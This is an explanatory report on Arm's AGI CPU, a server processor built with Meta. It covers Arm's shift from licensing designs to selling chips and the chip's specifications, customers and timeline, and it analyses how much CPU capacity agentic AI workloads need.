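# Arm's AGI CPU: competing with x86 and with Arm's own licensees

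## What did Arm sell before it sold chips?

Arm Holdings, a company based in Cambridge, England, designs processors. From its foundation in 1990 until March 2026, it left making and selling chips to its licensees, which paid for the right to use its designs and then paid a royalty on almost every chip they shipped. Licensees' chips run more than 99% of the world's smartphones, and over the past eight years they have also spread through the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Arm now also offers its own server processor, the AGI CPU. (The name is a brand and does not refer to artificial general intelligence.) The chip competes with Intel's and AMD's server processors, but it also enters a market where Arm's licensees sell or use their own chips. How much that matters to licensees depends on what they had been buying from Arm and why they were content to buy it.

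### Processors and instruction sets

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor in a computer. It runs the operating system and ordinary programs, which are long sequences of varied steps where the next step often depends on an earlier result. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and other AI accelerators are more specialized and perform the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers at once. This suits the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation.

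An accelerator cannot run a server alone. When somebody sends a question to a chatbot, a CPU takes the request from the network, turns the text into numbers, queues it with other requests, hands it to the accelerator and sends the answer back. According to Smith and Cutress (2025) in *Arm 2026 Q1 Financials*, the best-known pairing of CPU and accelerator is Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which combines Grace, an Arm-based CPU, with Blackwell GPUs. A CPU can also handle some AI work without an accelerator.

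Every CPU has an instruction set (Arm also calls it an "architecture"), which is the list of basic commands the processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another point in the program if the last result was zero. Each command is a pattern of bits. Programmers usually write in a language such as C, and a program called a compiler translates their code into the commands of one particular instruction set.

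Most servers use either the x86 instruction set, which belongs to Intel and AMD, or Arm's. The two offer broadly similar operations but encode them differently. An x86 instruction is one to fifteen bytes long, while an instruction in Arm's standard 64-bit set is always four. A program compiled for one therefore can't run directly on a processor built for the other.

Anyone with an x86 program's source code can recompile it for Arm, and much of it will work at the first attempt. The rest can take longer to convert. Some libraries contain passages written by hand in x86 instructions for speed, and some commercial programs exist only in an x86 version. Programs that use several cores at once may depend, without their programmers' knowledge, on x86's stricter rules about the order in which one core's changes to memory become visible to another, and the resulting bugs on Arm are hard to find.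 Translation software can convert an x86 program as it runs, but this usually makes the program slower. Apple needed years and billions of dollars to move its Macs from Intel's chips to its own Arm-based ones, according to *RISC-V v Arm*, an article in the trade publication Electronic Specifier.

Software accumulates around whichever instruction set came first. Arm acknowledged in its annual report for the year to March 2025 that a new architecture has difficulty displacing an old one that already has software written for it. Existing software protected Arm in phones, and Intel and AMD in servers.

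### What a licensee buys

Arm's products differ in how much of the chip Arm has already designed when the buyer takes over.

An **architecture licence** leaves the most work to the buyer, who receives the specification of the instruction set and the right to design processor cores that follow it. A core is the part of a CPU that carries out instructions, and a modern server chip has dozens of them or more than a hundred. The licensee's engineers decide how their core will fetch, reorder and execute instructions, check that it behaves exactly as the specification requires, and then design the rest of the chip. As a rough guide to the time involved, Arm says that designing one of its own new processors takes two to three years and developing a chip takes another two to three. The licensee gets a core that no competitor has and that still runs existing Arm software. One example is Nvidia's Vera,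 a server CPU with cores that Nvidia designed itself.

Under a **core licence**, the buyer gets a core that Arm has already designed and tested. It comes as a detailed description in a hardware language, which chip-design software can turn into circuits. The buyer then chooses how many cores to use, links them to one another and to memory, adds connections for accelerators and networks, lays out the chip, and pays a factory to make it. Arm also licenses many of these other parts. SiliconANGLE's *Arm launches 136-core AGI CPU for data centers* (2026) mentions a mesh interconnect, which is a small network that joins the cores, and supporting blocks for jobs such as regulating voltage.

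Amazon's Graviton4 is a server chip that uses the Neoverse V2, a core licensed from Arm's server family. Google's Axion and Nvidia's Grace use the same core. The three companies have competing interests, but they started from the same core design, and their chips differ in what each company put around it.

Arm licenses its designs under several types of contract. Smith and Cutress describe Total Access as all-encompassing and Flexible Access as the plan for research and development. At the end of March 2026, Arm had 56 Total Access and 329 Flexible Access licences in force, according to its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026).

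With a **compute subsystem**, or CSS, Arm does some of the design work that a core licence leaves to the buyer. Arm joins the cores to the interconnect and other components and tests the block as a unit. It can also supply a "hardened" version, in which it has already worked out the physical layout of the circuits for a given manufacturing process. The licensee designs the rest of the chip and has a factory make it. Microsoft built its Cobalt 100 server chip this way. By the middle of 2025, Smith and Cutress report, ten companies held 16 subsystem licences between them, more than double the number a year before, and six of the 16 were for servers and other infrastructure. Buyers have less freedom to make their chips different from everyone else's, but the growth in licences suggests that many of them would rather save time.

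Arm sells the AGI CPU as a **complete chip**, so the customer designs no part of the processor. The customer receives a packaged chip, puts it into servers and runs software on it. Arm takes on jobs that its licensees used to do, including ordering production from an outside factory, forecasting demand and holding stock. It now lists manufacturing defects, excess inventory and advance purchase commitments among its business risks, all of which were minor when it sold only designs.

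### Licence fees and royalties

Arm charges its licensees a licence fee and royalties. The licence fee buys access to Arm's technology, and the licensee owes it even if no chip reaches the market. The royalty is a payment on each chip shipped, which Arm has typically set as either a percentage of the chip's average selling price or a fixed sum per unit. It usually rises as the licensee puts more of Arm's products into the chip.

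Arm gave rough royalty rates on a call with analysts in July 2025, which Smith and Cutress recorded. The rate is 2.5% to 3% for chips with the Armv8 generation of the instruction set and nearer 5% for cores of the newer Armv9 generation. For compute subsystems it is around 10% and will be higher in the next generation. Arm's managers had once thought 10% was close to the maximum.

At those rates, a server chip priced at $4,000, a round number for illustration, would earn Arm $100 to $120 if it used an Armv8 design, about $200 with Armv9 cores, and about $400 with a subsystem. A $40 phone chip with Armv9 cores would earn it $2. Electronic Specifier puts Arm's royalties in general at $0.10 to $2.00 per chip, but that range cannot hold for servers if the percentages are right. heise online's *ARM*, a news report on the company's results for the year to March 2026, also says server chips are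 far more lucrative for Arm, because data-centre CPUs cost thousands of dollars each and phone processors only dozens.

Percentage royalties are harder to apply when a cloud company makes a chip for its own data centres, because it never sells the chip as a part and so the chip has no market price. The contracts are private, but they could set a fixed fee or an agreed price on which to calculate the royalty.

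Arm spends money on a core years before the first chip ships, and it can still be collecting royalties on the same design a decade after that. With the AGI CPU, Arm charges customers for the chip itself, as other chip sellers do, instead of collecting a royalty from a licensee.

### From phones to servers

Acorn Computers, Apple and the chipmaker VLSI Technology set up Arm as a joint venture in 1990. An early product was a battery-powered forerunner of the tablet computer, so the engineers had to get useful work out of very little power. Mobile phone makers wanted the same efficiency, and from the mid-1990s they adopted Arm's processors in large numbers.

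Low power use matters in data centres too, because the grid can supply only so much power to one site. But it did not remove the software problem, and for years Arm made little progress in servers. In October 2018 Arm announced Neoverse, a family of designs made for servers and network equipment rather than adapted from phones. A month later Amazon introduced Graviton, its own Arm-based chip for its cloud service. The first Graviton used an older Arm core, and Graviton2, announced at the end of 2019, was the first to use a Neoverse core. Microsoft followed with Cobalt in November 2023 and Google with Axion in April 2024.

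The cloud companies led the move to Arm servers, and they were well placed to do so. They write and compile much of their own software, so they can move it themselves, and they spread the cost over enormous numbers of machines. They could also offer Arm servers to outside customers at a lower price and let those customers decide which programs were worth moving. Arm's licence model suited them as well. Intel and AMD sold finished processors, whereas Arm licensed designs, so a cloud company could build its own processor and leave out whatever its data centres did not need.

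### The "Switzerland" of the chip industry

Hermann Hauser, a co-founder of Acorn who helped create Arm, called the company the Switzerland of the semiconductor industry in 2020, when Nvidia was trying to buy it. He meant that Arm dealt even-handedly with competing firms. Its customers still include competitors: Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Samsung, as well as Intel and AMD, the owners of x86.

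The most valuable part of this arrangement for a licensee was probably the freedom to talk openly with Arm. A core that Arm starts today may not reach a finished chip for four to six years, so Arm needs to know early what its customers intend to build. Arm says its close ties to customers' research departments give it "unique visibility" into their product pipelines, which few companies would allow a direct competitor to have.

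Licensees also got a cheaper core, because Arm spreads the cost of each design over many buyers, and they all use the same Arm software. Arm earned more when any licensee sold more, and it had no chip of its own to favour, so it had no obvious reason to withhold its best core from a particular customer or deliver it late.

Until recently, Arm had no stake in which chip the final customer bought, but it could still press for a larger share of its own customers' revenue. According to heise online, Arm apparently once tried and failed to base its smartphone fees on the price of the whole phone instead of the processor.

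SoftBank Group, a Japanese technology and investment company, has controlled Arm since September 2016, when it bought the company and took it off the stock market. SoftBank sold about a tenth of the shares to the public in September 2023 and still held 87.1% in May 2025. Under terms described in Arm's prospectus for the 2023 sale, SoftBank may nominate seven of Arm's eight directors while it owns more than 70%, though three of the seven must be independent. Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, chairs Arm's board, and Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, joined SoftBank's board in 2023. Licensees had little to fear from SoftBank's control while it was mainly an investor. But SoftBank has since formed its own AI plans, and its AI computing business is now one of Arm's named customers. On the July 2025 call, Haas spoke of working out which strategy would best serve those plans.

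By then Arm was already becoming less neutral. In its report for the year to March 2025, Arm wrote that its partners and customers compete "with each other and with us in various markets". It disclosed that it had advised on or designed chips for some customers and was exploring products that included complete chips. Two months later Haas told analysts that Arm might go beyond subsystems to whole chips, and Smith and Cutress noted that Arm had recently hired some engineers for that purpose. After the launch, Arm warned that customers who see a conflict of interest might withhold their plans, demand better terms, switch to another architecture or sue.

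Arm (2026) announced the AGI CPU, the first production chip it had offered for sale, on 24 March. It presented the chip as a third way to buy its technology, alongside licensed designs and compute subsystems. Haas said that licensing would continue and that the market had room for many players, the trade publication AEI (2026) reported the next day. But companies that had shared their plans with Arm when it was their supplier now had to deal with it as a possible rival.

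## What is the AGI CPU, and why did Arm and Meta build it?

The AGI CPU is a server processor with up to 136 of Arm's Neoverse V3 cores. Arm developed it with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. On paper it resembles the Cobalt 200, a chip from Microsoft, which is an Arm licensee. The server trade site ServeTheHome pointed out at the launch that the Cobalt 200 has 132 cores of the same type. But Microsoft keeps Cobalt for its own data centres, while Arm sells the AGI CPU to other companies.

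### Inside the chip

Arm presented the design in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on new processors. According to ServeTheHome's *Arm’s AGI Data Center CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the processor consists of two chiplets, separate pieces of silicon in one package. Splitting a large chip this way cuts waste because a manufacturing defect spoils only one chiplet. Each chiplet has more than 50 billion transistors. TSMC makes the chiplets with N3P, a proven version of its 3-nanometre process. ServeTheHome suspected that Arm either did not want to risk using the newer 2-nanometre process or could not get access to it.

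A chiplet contains 35 tiles of two cores each, which makes 140 cores in the package. Arm switches on no more than 136, so it can still sell a chip in which a few cores came out faulty. (ServeTheHome also gives a total of 144, but that contradicts its own count of 70 per chiplet, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) has 70 as well.)

Arm's chip team started from the company's compute subsystem for the V3 core. Microsoft also started from a Neoverse subsystem for Cobalt 200, so licensees can begin with much the same block as Arm.

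The package has twelve channels of DDR5, the standard type of server memory. At the top speed of 8,800 million transfers a second, with 8 bytes per transfer, each channel carries 70.4 gigabytes a second and all twelve carry 845. Divided among 136 cores, that is 6.2 gigabytes a second each, which Arm rounds to 6 in its advertising. This assumes one memory module per channel. Fitting two gives the server more memory but limits the speed to 6,400 million transfers a second, which reduces each core's share to about 4.5 gigabytes a second. Arm also has a 64-core version, where each core gets about 13 gigabytes a second, which would suit programs that spend much of their time waiting for data.

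A core sometimes needs data from memory attached to the other chiplet. The link between the chiplets carries about 1 terabyte a second in each direction, more than the memory can deliver, so its bandwidth should rarely be the bottleneck, though crossing it still takes time. Software can treat the package as one large processor or as two halves, each with its own memory. ServeTheHome mentions low memory delays for the second arrangement.

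Each core runs one thread (a sequence of instructions), while many x86 server cores run two. When one of the two threads waits for memory, the other can use the idle circuits, so the core does more work in total, but each thread's speed depends on what the other is doing. Running one thread per core makes performance steadier, which Arm emphasized at the launch. However, the core sits idle while its only thread waits, so fast memory matters more to this design. Haas has also argued that single-threaded cores simplify the software for AI agents, since an operator can give each job its own core.

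Arm rates the chip's thermal design power, the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove under sustained load, at 300 watts. That is 2.2 watts per core, including the power used by the rest of the chip. The versions with many cores normally run at 3.2 gigahertz and can reach 3.5. Only the 64-core version reaches 3.7 gigahertz in the August specifications, although launch coverage in All About Circuits gave that speed for all 136 cores.

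The chip has 96 lanes of PCIe 6, the latest generation of the usual connection inside servers, for accelerators, network cards and storage. Each lane carries roughly 8 gigabytes a second each way, so together they carry about 770, close to the memory bandwidth. Arm intended the two to match. A processor that feeds accelerators spends much of its time moving data from memory to those lanes, and a mismatch would leave some of the faster side's bandwidth unused. The same lanes can connect extra memory through a standard called CXL, which has become popular now that memory is in short supply.

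### How many fit in a rack

A server rack has a fixed supply of power and cooling, and Arm designed the AGI CPU to fit as many cores as possible within those limits. Arm advertises up to 8,160 cores in an air-cooled rack and more than 45,000 in a liquid-cooled one. Both figures come from *Announcing Arm AGI CPU*, the launch post by Mohamed Awad, head of Arm's cloud AI business.

The air-cooled rack holds 30 blades, which are thin servers that slide in one above another. Each blade carries two chips, each with its own memory and connections. The server maker Supermicro designed the liquid-cooled rack.

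| | Air-cooled rack | Liquid-cooled rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30 × 2 = 60 | 336 |
| Cores | 60 × 136 = 8,160 | 336 × 136 = 45,696 |
| CPU power, at 300 watts each | 18 kW | 100.8 kW |
| Power available to the rack | 36 kW | 200 kW |
| Cores per kilowatt of rack power | 227 | 228 |

In both designs, the processors account for half of the rack's power. The other half covers memory, network cards, storage, power-conversion losses and, in the air-cooled rack, powerful fans.

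A liquid-cooled rack holds 5.6 times as many cores as an air-cooled one, but needs 5.6 times as much power. An operator with 10 megawatts for its racks could therefore run about 2.3 million cores in either about 280 air-cooled racks or 50 liquid-cooled ones. The liquid-cooled design saves floor space, and any electricity it saves comes from air conditioning, which these figures leave out. Most companies that rent space in an ordinary data centre could not use a 200-kilowatt liquid-cooled rack.

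Memory may be the harder limit. With one module per channel, the air-cooled rack needs 720 memory modules and the liquid-cooled rack needs 4,032, and memory has been scarce and expensive this year.

By October 2026 Supermicro had an intermediate rack size. Arm (2026) described it when writing about the summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs. The liquid-cooled rack is the standard width for that group's equipment and holds 128 chips, with a total of 17,408 cores and 38.4 kilowatts of processor power. The 336-chip version uses a wider frame.

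Arm says a full rack does more than twice the work of a comparable x86 rack. At launch, Arm based this claim on its own estimates.

### Why Meta wanted it

Arm and Meta began working on the chip in 2023. Meta wanted another supplier of server processors and a chip that other companies could also buy. Arm spent $71 million on a laboratory in Austin, Texas, as part of the work.

Meta buys processors in enormous numbers, so it has good reason to want a second or third supplier. It also wanted to share the chip, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft chose to keep their server chips from competitors. An exclusive chip would have left Meta to pay the whole cost of development. With more buyers, the cost per chip falls, server makers have a reason to build around the product, and Arm has a reason to pay for a successor. Meta probably also saw little to lose, since it makes its money from advertising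 and a rival would not gain its users by having the same processor.

Meta has also long shared its hardware designs, and it founded the Open Compute Project in 2011, when it was still called Facebook. In April, Arm's Eddie Ramirez announced in *From deployment to open standards* (2026) that Arm was giving the project its reference server designs for the AGI CPU, including the firmware framework that other manufacturers need to build their own versions. At the October summit, Arm and Meta presented their joint work on racks, including Meta's Yosemite V5 rack design.

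Meta plans to run its apps on the chip and to pair it with MTIA, the AI accelerator that Meta designs for itself. The two companies have committed to working together on several generations.

At the launch, Haas said Arm built the chip mainly because partners had asked for it. Those partners are more likely to be Meta or companies too small to pay for a chip design than Amazon or Nvidia, which have their own server processors. Arm also pitches the AGI CPU to businesses that already run Arm software in a public cloud and want to run it in their own buildings. Until now, these businesses could rent Amazon's Graviton processors but not buy them.

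Haas's other reason was agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. An agent that fixes a program might search the files, change a line, compile the code, run the tests and start again. The model runs on accelerators, but most of the other steps are ordinary computing that runs on CPUs. In *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure joins the Arm AGI CPU ecosystem as agentic AI*, Awad cited an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that such tool use takes up 42% of the execution time in agentic coding. Coding agents need more CPU time than agents that mostly read and write text, because compiling and testing are heavy work for a processor.

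An outside chip-design firm apparently did some of the work on the first generation. On Arm's July call with analysts, *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), managers said they hoped to raise profit margins over the next couple of years by taking over that work.

### Who is buying

At the launch Arm named eight customers besides Meta and said that they "will deploy" the chip.

| Customer | Business | Planned use |
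|---|---|---|
| Meta | Social media | Its apps, and work alongside its own accelerators |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and other AI services | Coordinating large AI workloads |
| Cerebras | AI accelerators | Managing its accelerators |
| Positron | AI accelerators | Working with its accelerators to run models |
| Rebellions | AI accelerators (South Korea) | Servers that combine its chips with Arm's |
| SK Telecom | Telecommunications (South Korea) | AI data centres with Rebellions' accelerators |
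| Cloudflare | Internet delivery and security | Agents and general computing in its network |
| F5 | Application delivery and security | Not specified |
| SAP | Business software | AI-based business applications |

Three of the nine make accelerators but no well-known server CPU. They need a processor to go with their products, and until recently that processor usually came from Intel or AMD.

The phrase "will deploy" is Arm's, and some of the customers were more guarded. OpenAI's Sachin Katti wrote that the chip "will play an important role in our infrastructure as we scale". Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, called Arm's move "a positive step for the ecosystem" but did not mention buying the chip. According to Arm's *The agentic inflection point*, SK Telecom's first step was an agreement in April to test, in its data centre, a server with Rebellions' accelerators and the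 AGI CPU.

Verda, a European cloud company, announced in April that it would use the chip alongside Nvidia's GPU systems. Oracle's cloud business joined in June, though its executive said only that it was "excited to explore" what the chip could do. Arm's wording was firmer by late November, when it announced that the AGI CPU "is coming to Oracle Cloud Infrastructure". The Next Web's *ByteDance and Oracle are using Arm’s in-house AGI CPU* also named ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a customer. On the July call, Haas mentioned several new customers in the United States and China but did not identify the Chinese ones.

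Arm also published a much longer list of more than 50 companies that support its move into chips, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and even Intel's contract-manufacturing business. Support here means a friendly statement, so the list doesn't show who is buying the chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, praised the long partnership with Arm without mentioning the AGI CPU, and Amazon's James Hamilton wrote about the success of Graviton. Some supporters may still become customers. FuriosaAI, a South Korean accelerator company, was on the list in March and by October was demonstrating a system with the AGI CPU.

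Arm reported purchase orders from several customers with its November results, some of them for delivery in 2027, according to the Chinese news report *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润1.30亿美元降45%* (凤凰网, 2026). Arm did not name the customers or give the number of chips. Meta is the most likely customer, given its part in the design. Public information does not show which other companies have signed orders and which are still testing.

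Most customers will buy the chip inside a finished server. Arm named ASRock Rack, Lenovo, Quanta Computer and Supermicro as manufacturing partners, and all but Quanta were taking orders for systems on launch day.

### Price

Arm announced the AGI CPU without a price. Large buyers of server processors negotiate their own terms anyway, and smaller ones will see a price for the whole server. Arm estimated that the chip could save operators up to $10 billion in capital spending per gigawatt of data-centre capacity, but its announcement didn't include the prices for the chip and the x86 alternative that such an estimate requires.

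The chip's price may also still change. Suppliers had been raising their prices, and at the time of the July call Arm's managers were still deciding how much of the increase to pass on to customers. Arm expected a gross margin of around 40% on the first generation, so making the chip would cost about 60 cents for every dollar of sales.

### When it ships

Arm has given several dates for the chip, but they can be reconciled. In March it said that "early systems" were available immediately and that the chip would be more broadly available in the second half of the year. Early systems are typically small batches that let customers test their software and server makers finish their designs.

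In July Haas said that Arm had delivered "initial product" to several customers. On the same call Jason Child, the chief financial officer, said that Arm would start shipping "at the end of this year". Wang (2026), in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028*, took this to mean the end of calendar 2026. But Child may have meant the fiscal year, which ends on 31 March 2027, since Arm's managers mostly spoke in fiscal years and quarters on that call. They promised a fuller forecast of chip sales before Arm's fourth quarter, which begins in January.

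The November results fit that reading, since Arm now expects the first commercial deliveries in the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2027, which is January to March 2027. July's date and November's are therefore probably the same, and appear to differ only because they use different calendars. Compared with March, there does seem to be a modest delay, since most readers would have taken "the second half of the year" to end in December.

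Arm's October post on the Open Compute summit makes this slightly less clear, because it refers to "production systems" and a shift from product launch to "deployment and proof". The systems on show may well have contained the final chip, but Arm's forecast three weeks later still put commercial deliveries in the future. As of early December 2026, customers have test units and have placed orders, but Arm has not begun regular deliveries.

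Supply, not demand, seems to be holding Arm back. Haas told analysts in July that wafers, memory, test capacity and substrates (the boards that chips sit on inside their packages) were all hard to get. Arm had secured enough manufacturing capacity for its first sales target and was trying to find more. As a newcomer, Arm has to compete for these supplies with Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies, several of which are also its licensees.

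### Later generations

Arm intends the AGI CPU to be the first of a line. Awad wrote in March that follow-on products were "committed". *Arm Holdings Enters Chip Market With AGI CPU, Meta Signs On* (Suresh, 2026) cited a Reuters report that more designs were under way and would appear every 12 to 18 months. If that interval is counted from the launch, the second chip would arrive between March and September 2027, when customers would have had the first for only a few months. It would arrive in 2028 if the interval is counted from the first commercial deliveries.

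In July, Haas declined to discuss the next design but said it was "not a stretch" to expect more cores. Arm's chip started with fewer cores than the Graviton5 from Amazon, an Arm licensee, which already has 192.

Licensees will want to know whether Arm's own chips get new technology first. Awad promised that the chips and the licensed subsystems would develop in parallel, so that all of Arm's data-centre customers "move forward together". A September announcement from Arm covered both the AGI CPU and Neoverse CSS N4, a new subsystem for licensees (Patrizio, 2026, *Arm expands AI chip push with Neoverse CSS N4 and AGI CPU*). The first AGI CPU is a weak test of the promise, because Microsoft had a chip with the same V3 core before Arm did. The second will be a better test if it uses a newer core and licensees can compare when they and Arm's own engineers received it.

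## How large is the market for AI data centre CPUs, and who holds it?

Arm expects AI agents to need many more CPUs than chatbots do. If it is right, Arm could sell its own chips without taking sales from its licensees. Server CPU sales are at a record, and measurements confirm that some agents use CPUs heavily, though usage varies widely. The harder problem at present is making enough chips and memory to meet demand.

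### One agent task, step by step

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent why refunds rose last month. The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that passes messages between the model and its tools.

| Step | What happens | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | The model reads the question and writes a request for a tool | Accelerator |
| Tool call | The agent program reads the request, checks that it is allowed and starts the tool | CPU |
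| Code run | A sandbox runs a script, written by the model, that groups the refunds by product | CPU |
| Database query | A database looks up which supplier delivered the worst products | CPU, with memory and storage |
| Next model call | The model reads the results and either answers or asks for another tool | Accelerator |

The model only produces text, so something else has to carry out the actions that text specifies. A sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps faulty code away from the rest of the machine. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found that most of the agents they tested averaged between 12 and 62 rounds of the loop per task.

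The table has exceptions, because not all time spent outside the model is CPU time. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten agent applications and found that some sandboxes use GPUs, for instance to run scientific simulations. Web searches mostly wait for the network.

### How much of the work falls on the CPU

In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) ran five kinds of agent on two machines. One paired a 64-core Intel Xeon with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the other paired Nvidia's 72-core Grace CPU with the faster H200 GPU.

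| Task | Tool | Tool's share of time, RTX Pro 6000 | Tool's share of time, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a large document collection | Document search | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Chemistry, large molecules | Molecular modelling | 85% | 88% |
| Answering questions from the web | Text summarizer | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Coding | Running commands and code | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
| Mathematics | Online calculator | About 12% | About 23% |

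For coding, the share was higher on the second machine largely because its GPU finished the model's part sooner. If a task takes 60 seconds in the model and 40 in tools, the tools account for 40% of the time. A GPU twice as fast would raise that to 57%, although the CPU does no more work. Faster accelerators therefore give operators a reason to spend more on CPUs.

However, time is a poor guide to how much hardware an operator needs. On the H200 machine, excluding idle power use, the CPU used only 10% to 16% of the coding agent's energy with up to eight requests at once, rising to 33% with 128. For document search, the CPU's share was 61% throughout. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters. A larger model would usually take longer to answer, which would lower the tools' share of the time.

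Yuan and colleagues got much lower figures. They ran Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, with models of 27 and 31 billion parameters on two Nvidia H100 GPUs. Across five sets of tasks, tools took 2% to 29% of the time and the model took the rest. The highest figure came from research tasks with many web searches. On software engineering tasks, tools took at most 17.7%. Souvik Kundu, an Intel researcher, co-wrote both papers, so Intel's interest in selling CPUs probably doesn't explain the difference.

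Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Across the 144 tasks in *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model took 40% to 45% of the time and tools took 13% to 24%. Starting the sandbox and the agent took most of the rest. An operator could avoid some of that delay by keeping sandboxes ready, but this would tie up memory. Chang and colleagues found that tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model in five of their ten applications. In an agent that operates a desktop computer, the sandbox alone took more than 70% of the time.

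The demand also comes in bursts. In the Claude traces that *TraceLab* (2026) covers, 70% of tool calls finished within a second, while the 4.9% that lasted over a minute took up 92% of tool time. A running tool often occupies more than one core. *AgentLens* (2026) reports an average of about 1.3 busy cores for two common agent frameworks.

According to *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), more cores make an agent faster only when it is waiting for a tool that runs locally. The gain can be large when many tools are queuing for the same few cores. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) cites one such test, in which going from two cores to eight cut the delay by a factor of 13.

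### Arm's estimate: four times the CPUs per gigawatt

When it launched the AGI CPU, Arm estimated that data centres would need "more than 4x the current CPU capacity per GW" as companies use more agents. The announcement supported this only with a footnote, "Based on estimates". *Arm's $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design* (Burke, 2026) gives the underlying figure as 120 million cores per gigawatt, which puts the present level at about 30 million.

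At the 4.4 watts per core of Arm's air-cooled rack, 120 million cores would use about 530 megawatts, not counting cooling for the building. That would leave less than half of the gigawatt for the accelerators. The Stack quoted Haas acknowledging that it is difficult to fit so many CPUs into a data centre "already stuffed to the brim" with other chips. He offers the AGI CPU's low power use as the solution.

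Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, calculated that Arm's figure would mean about seven CPU servers for every GPU server. He suspected that the figure reflected Meta's recommendation systems more than data centres in general. Futurum itself forecast about one CPU per GPU, compared with one for every two or four accelerators when companies bought accelerators mainly for training.

By a rough calculation, Arm's estimate also depends on each accelerator serving about 600 agents at once. If the remaining 470 megawatts power accelerators at 2 kilowatts each, including the rest of their servers, there would be 235,000 accelerators, with about 510 CPU cores for each. An agent that spends 40% of its time running tools, and keeps 1.3 cores busy during that time, needs about half a core on average. Filling the cores would therefore take roughly 1,000 such agents per accelerator, and some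 600 of them would be waiting for the model at any moment. In the tests by Raj and colleagues, the H200's output rose much more slowly beyond 256 simultaneous requests.

If the operator instead reserves two cores for every agent, busy or not, about 255 agents per accelerator are enough, a much more realistic number. So Arm's estimate is plausible if each agent has its own cores, but looks high if agents share them. Haas favours separate cores, which would also increase chip sales. Chang and colleagues recommend pausing idle sandboxes so other jobs can use the hardware, because they found that some real sessions sat idle for minutes or hours between steps.

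Agents may also create work for CPUs elsewhere. TechSpot argued at the launch that agents would query databases and business systems at "machine speed", making millions of transactions where a person used to make dozens. Much of this new demand would come from software that companies already run on x86 servers, so Intel and AMD could benefit before Arm does.

### Sales and forecasts

In March 2026, Futurum forecast that the data centre CPU market would reach $76.6 billion by 2029, with growth accelerating to 34.9%, faster than for GPUs and other accelerators. If that is the growth rate for the final year, the market would grow by almost $20 billion in 2029. Arm's revenue target of $15 billion by fiscal year 2031 is about a fifth of Futurum's 2029 market, though the market would presumably be larger by 2031. Futurum does research and advisory work for many technology companies. It made the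 forecast before this summer's reports of steep price rises, which could increase the market's value without any increase in the supply of chips.

Sales so far support the forecast of growth. Unit sales of x86 server CPUs rose 20% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and set a record, according to Mercury Research figures in Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*. Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026) puts server CPU shipments in that quarter at 8.13 million.

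Revenue has grown faster than units. Intel's data centre revenue rose 59% in the year to the second quarter (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*). Higher prices and a shift to more expensive models probably account for much of the gap, although the revenue and unit figures cover different periods and Intel's data centre business sells more than CPUs.

*Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* (Lee and Li, 2026) reports a forecast by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, of 4.89 million servers of all kinds in the fourth quarter of 2026. That would be 5.5% more than in the third quarter and the strongest quarterly growth of the year, with Arm-based servers growing fastest.

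### What Arm's 50% share means

Arm says its share at the leading hyperscalers, the cloud companies with the largest data centres, rose from 15% in 2024 to more than 50% in 2025, and it expects more than 60% by the end of 2026. Its wording for this figure has changed. Arm described it as its share of "CPUs deployed by top hyperscalers" in November 2025 and as a share of "CPU compute" in May 2026. In the November 2026 results, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported them, it was a share of servers.

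These measures can give different results. A server may hold one CPU or several. A 192-core chip and a 64-core chip each count as one CPU, although the 192-core chip provides more computing capacity. If Arm's chips have more cores than the x86 chips they replace, Arm's share of "compute" could be well above its share of CPUs.

The figure must also refer to new servers, not all servers in use. A company that replaces a fifth of its servers each year could raise Arm's share of its fleet from 15% to at most about 35% in a year, even if it bought only Arm servers. Passing 50% in that time would require extremely fast expansion. The figure is consistent with Arm's launch announcement, in which Amazon's James Hamilton wrote that Graviton provided most of the computing capacity Amazon added in 2025.

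Arm bases its 60% forecast on Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion, Microsoft's Cobalt and Nvidia's platforms. Including Nvidia matters because a cloud company that buys a Grace Blackwell system mainly wants the GPUs, and the Arm-based CPU comes with them. That CPU displaces an x86 chip, but the purchase doesn't show that the buyer has moved its ordinary programs to Arm.

The share Arm claims in *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud* (Wang, 2026) also covers only the largest cloud companies. x86 probably remains much stronger among businesses that run their own servers, which have fewer engineers to move software between instruction sets.

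The research firm IDC measures the whole server market by revenue. Citing IDC's figures in June, Shilov (2026), in *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*, put Arm's share at over 45% and attributed its gains to GPU clusters and other high-end AI systems. ServerNews' *IDC* (2026) puts x86 at just over half, which is consistent with Arm's share because a few servers use neither instruction set.

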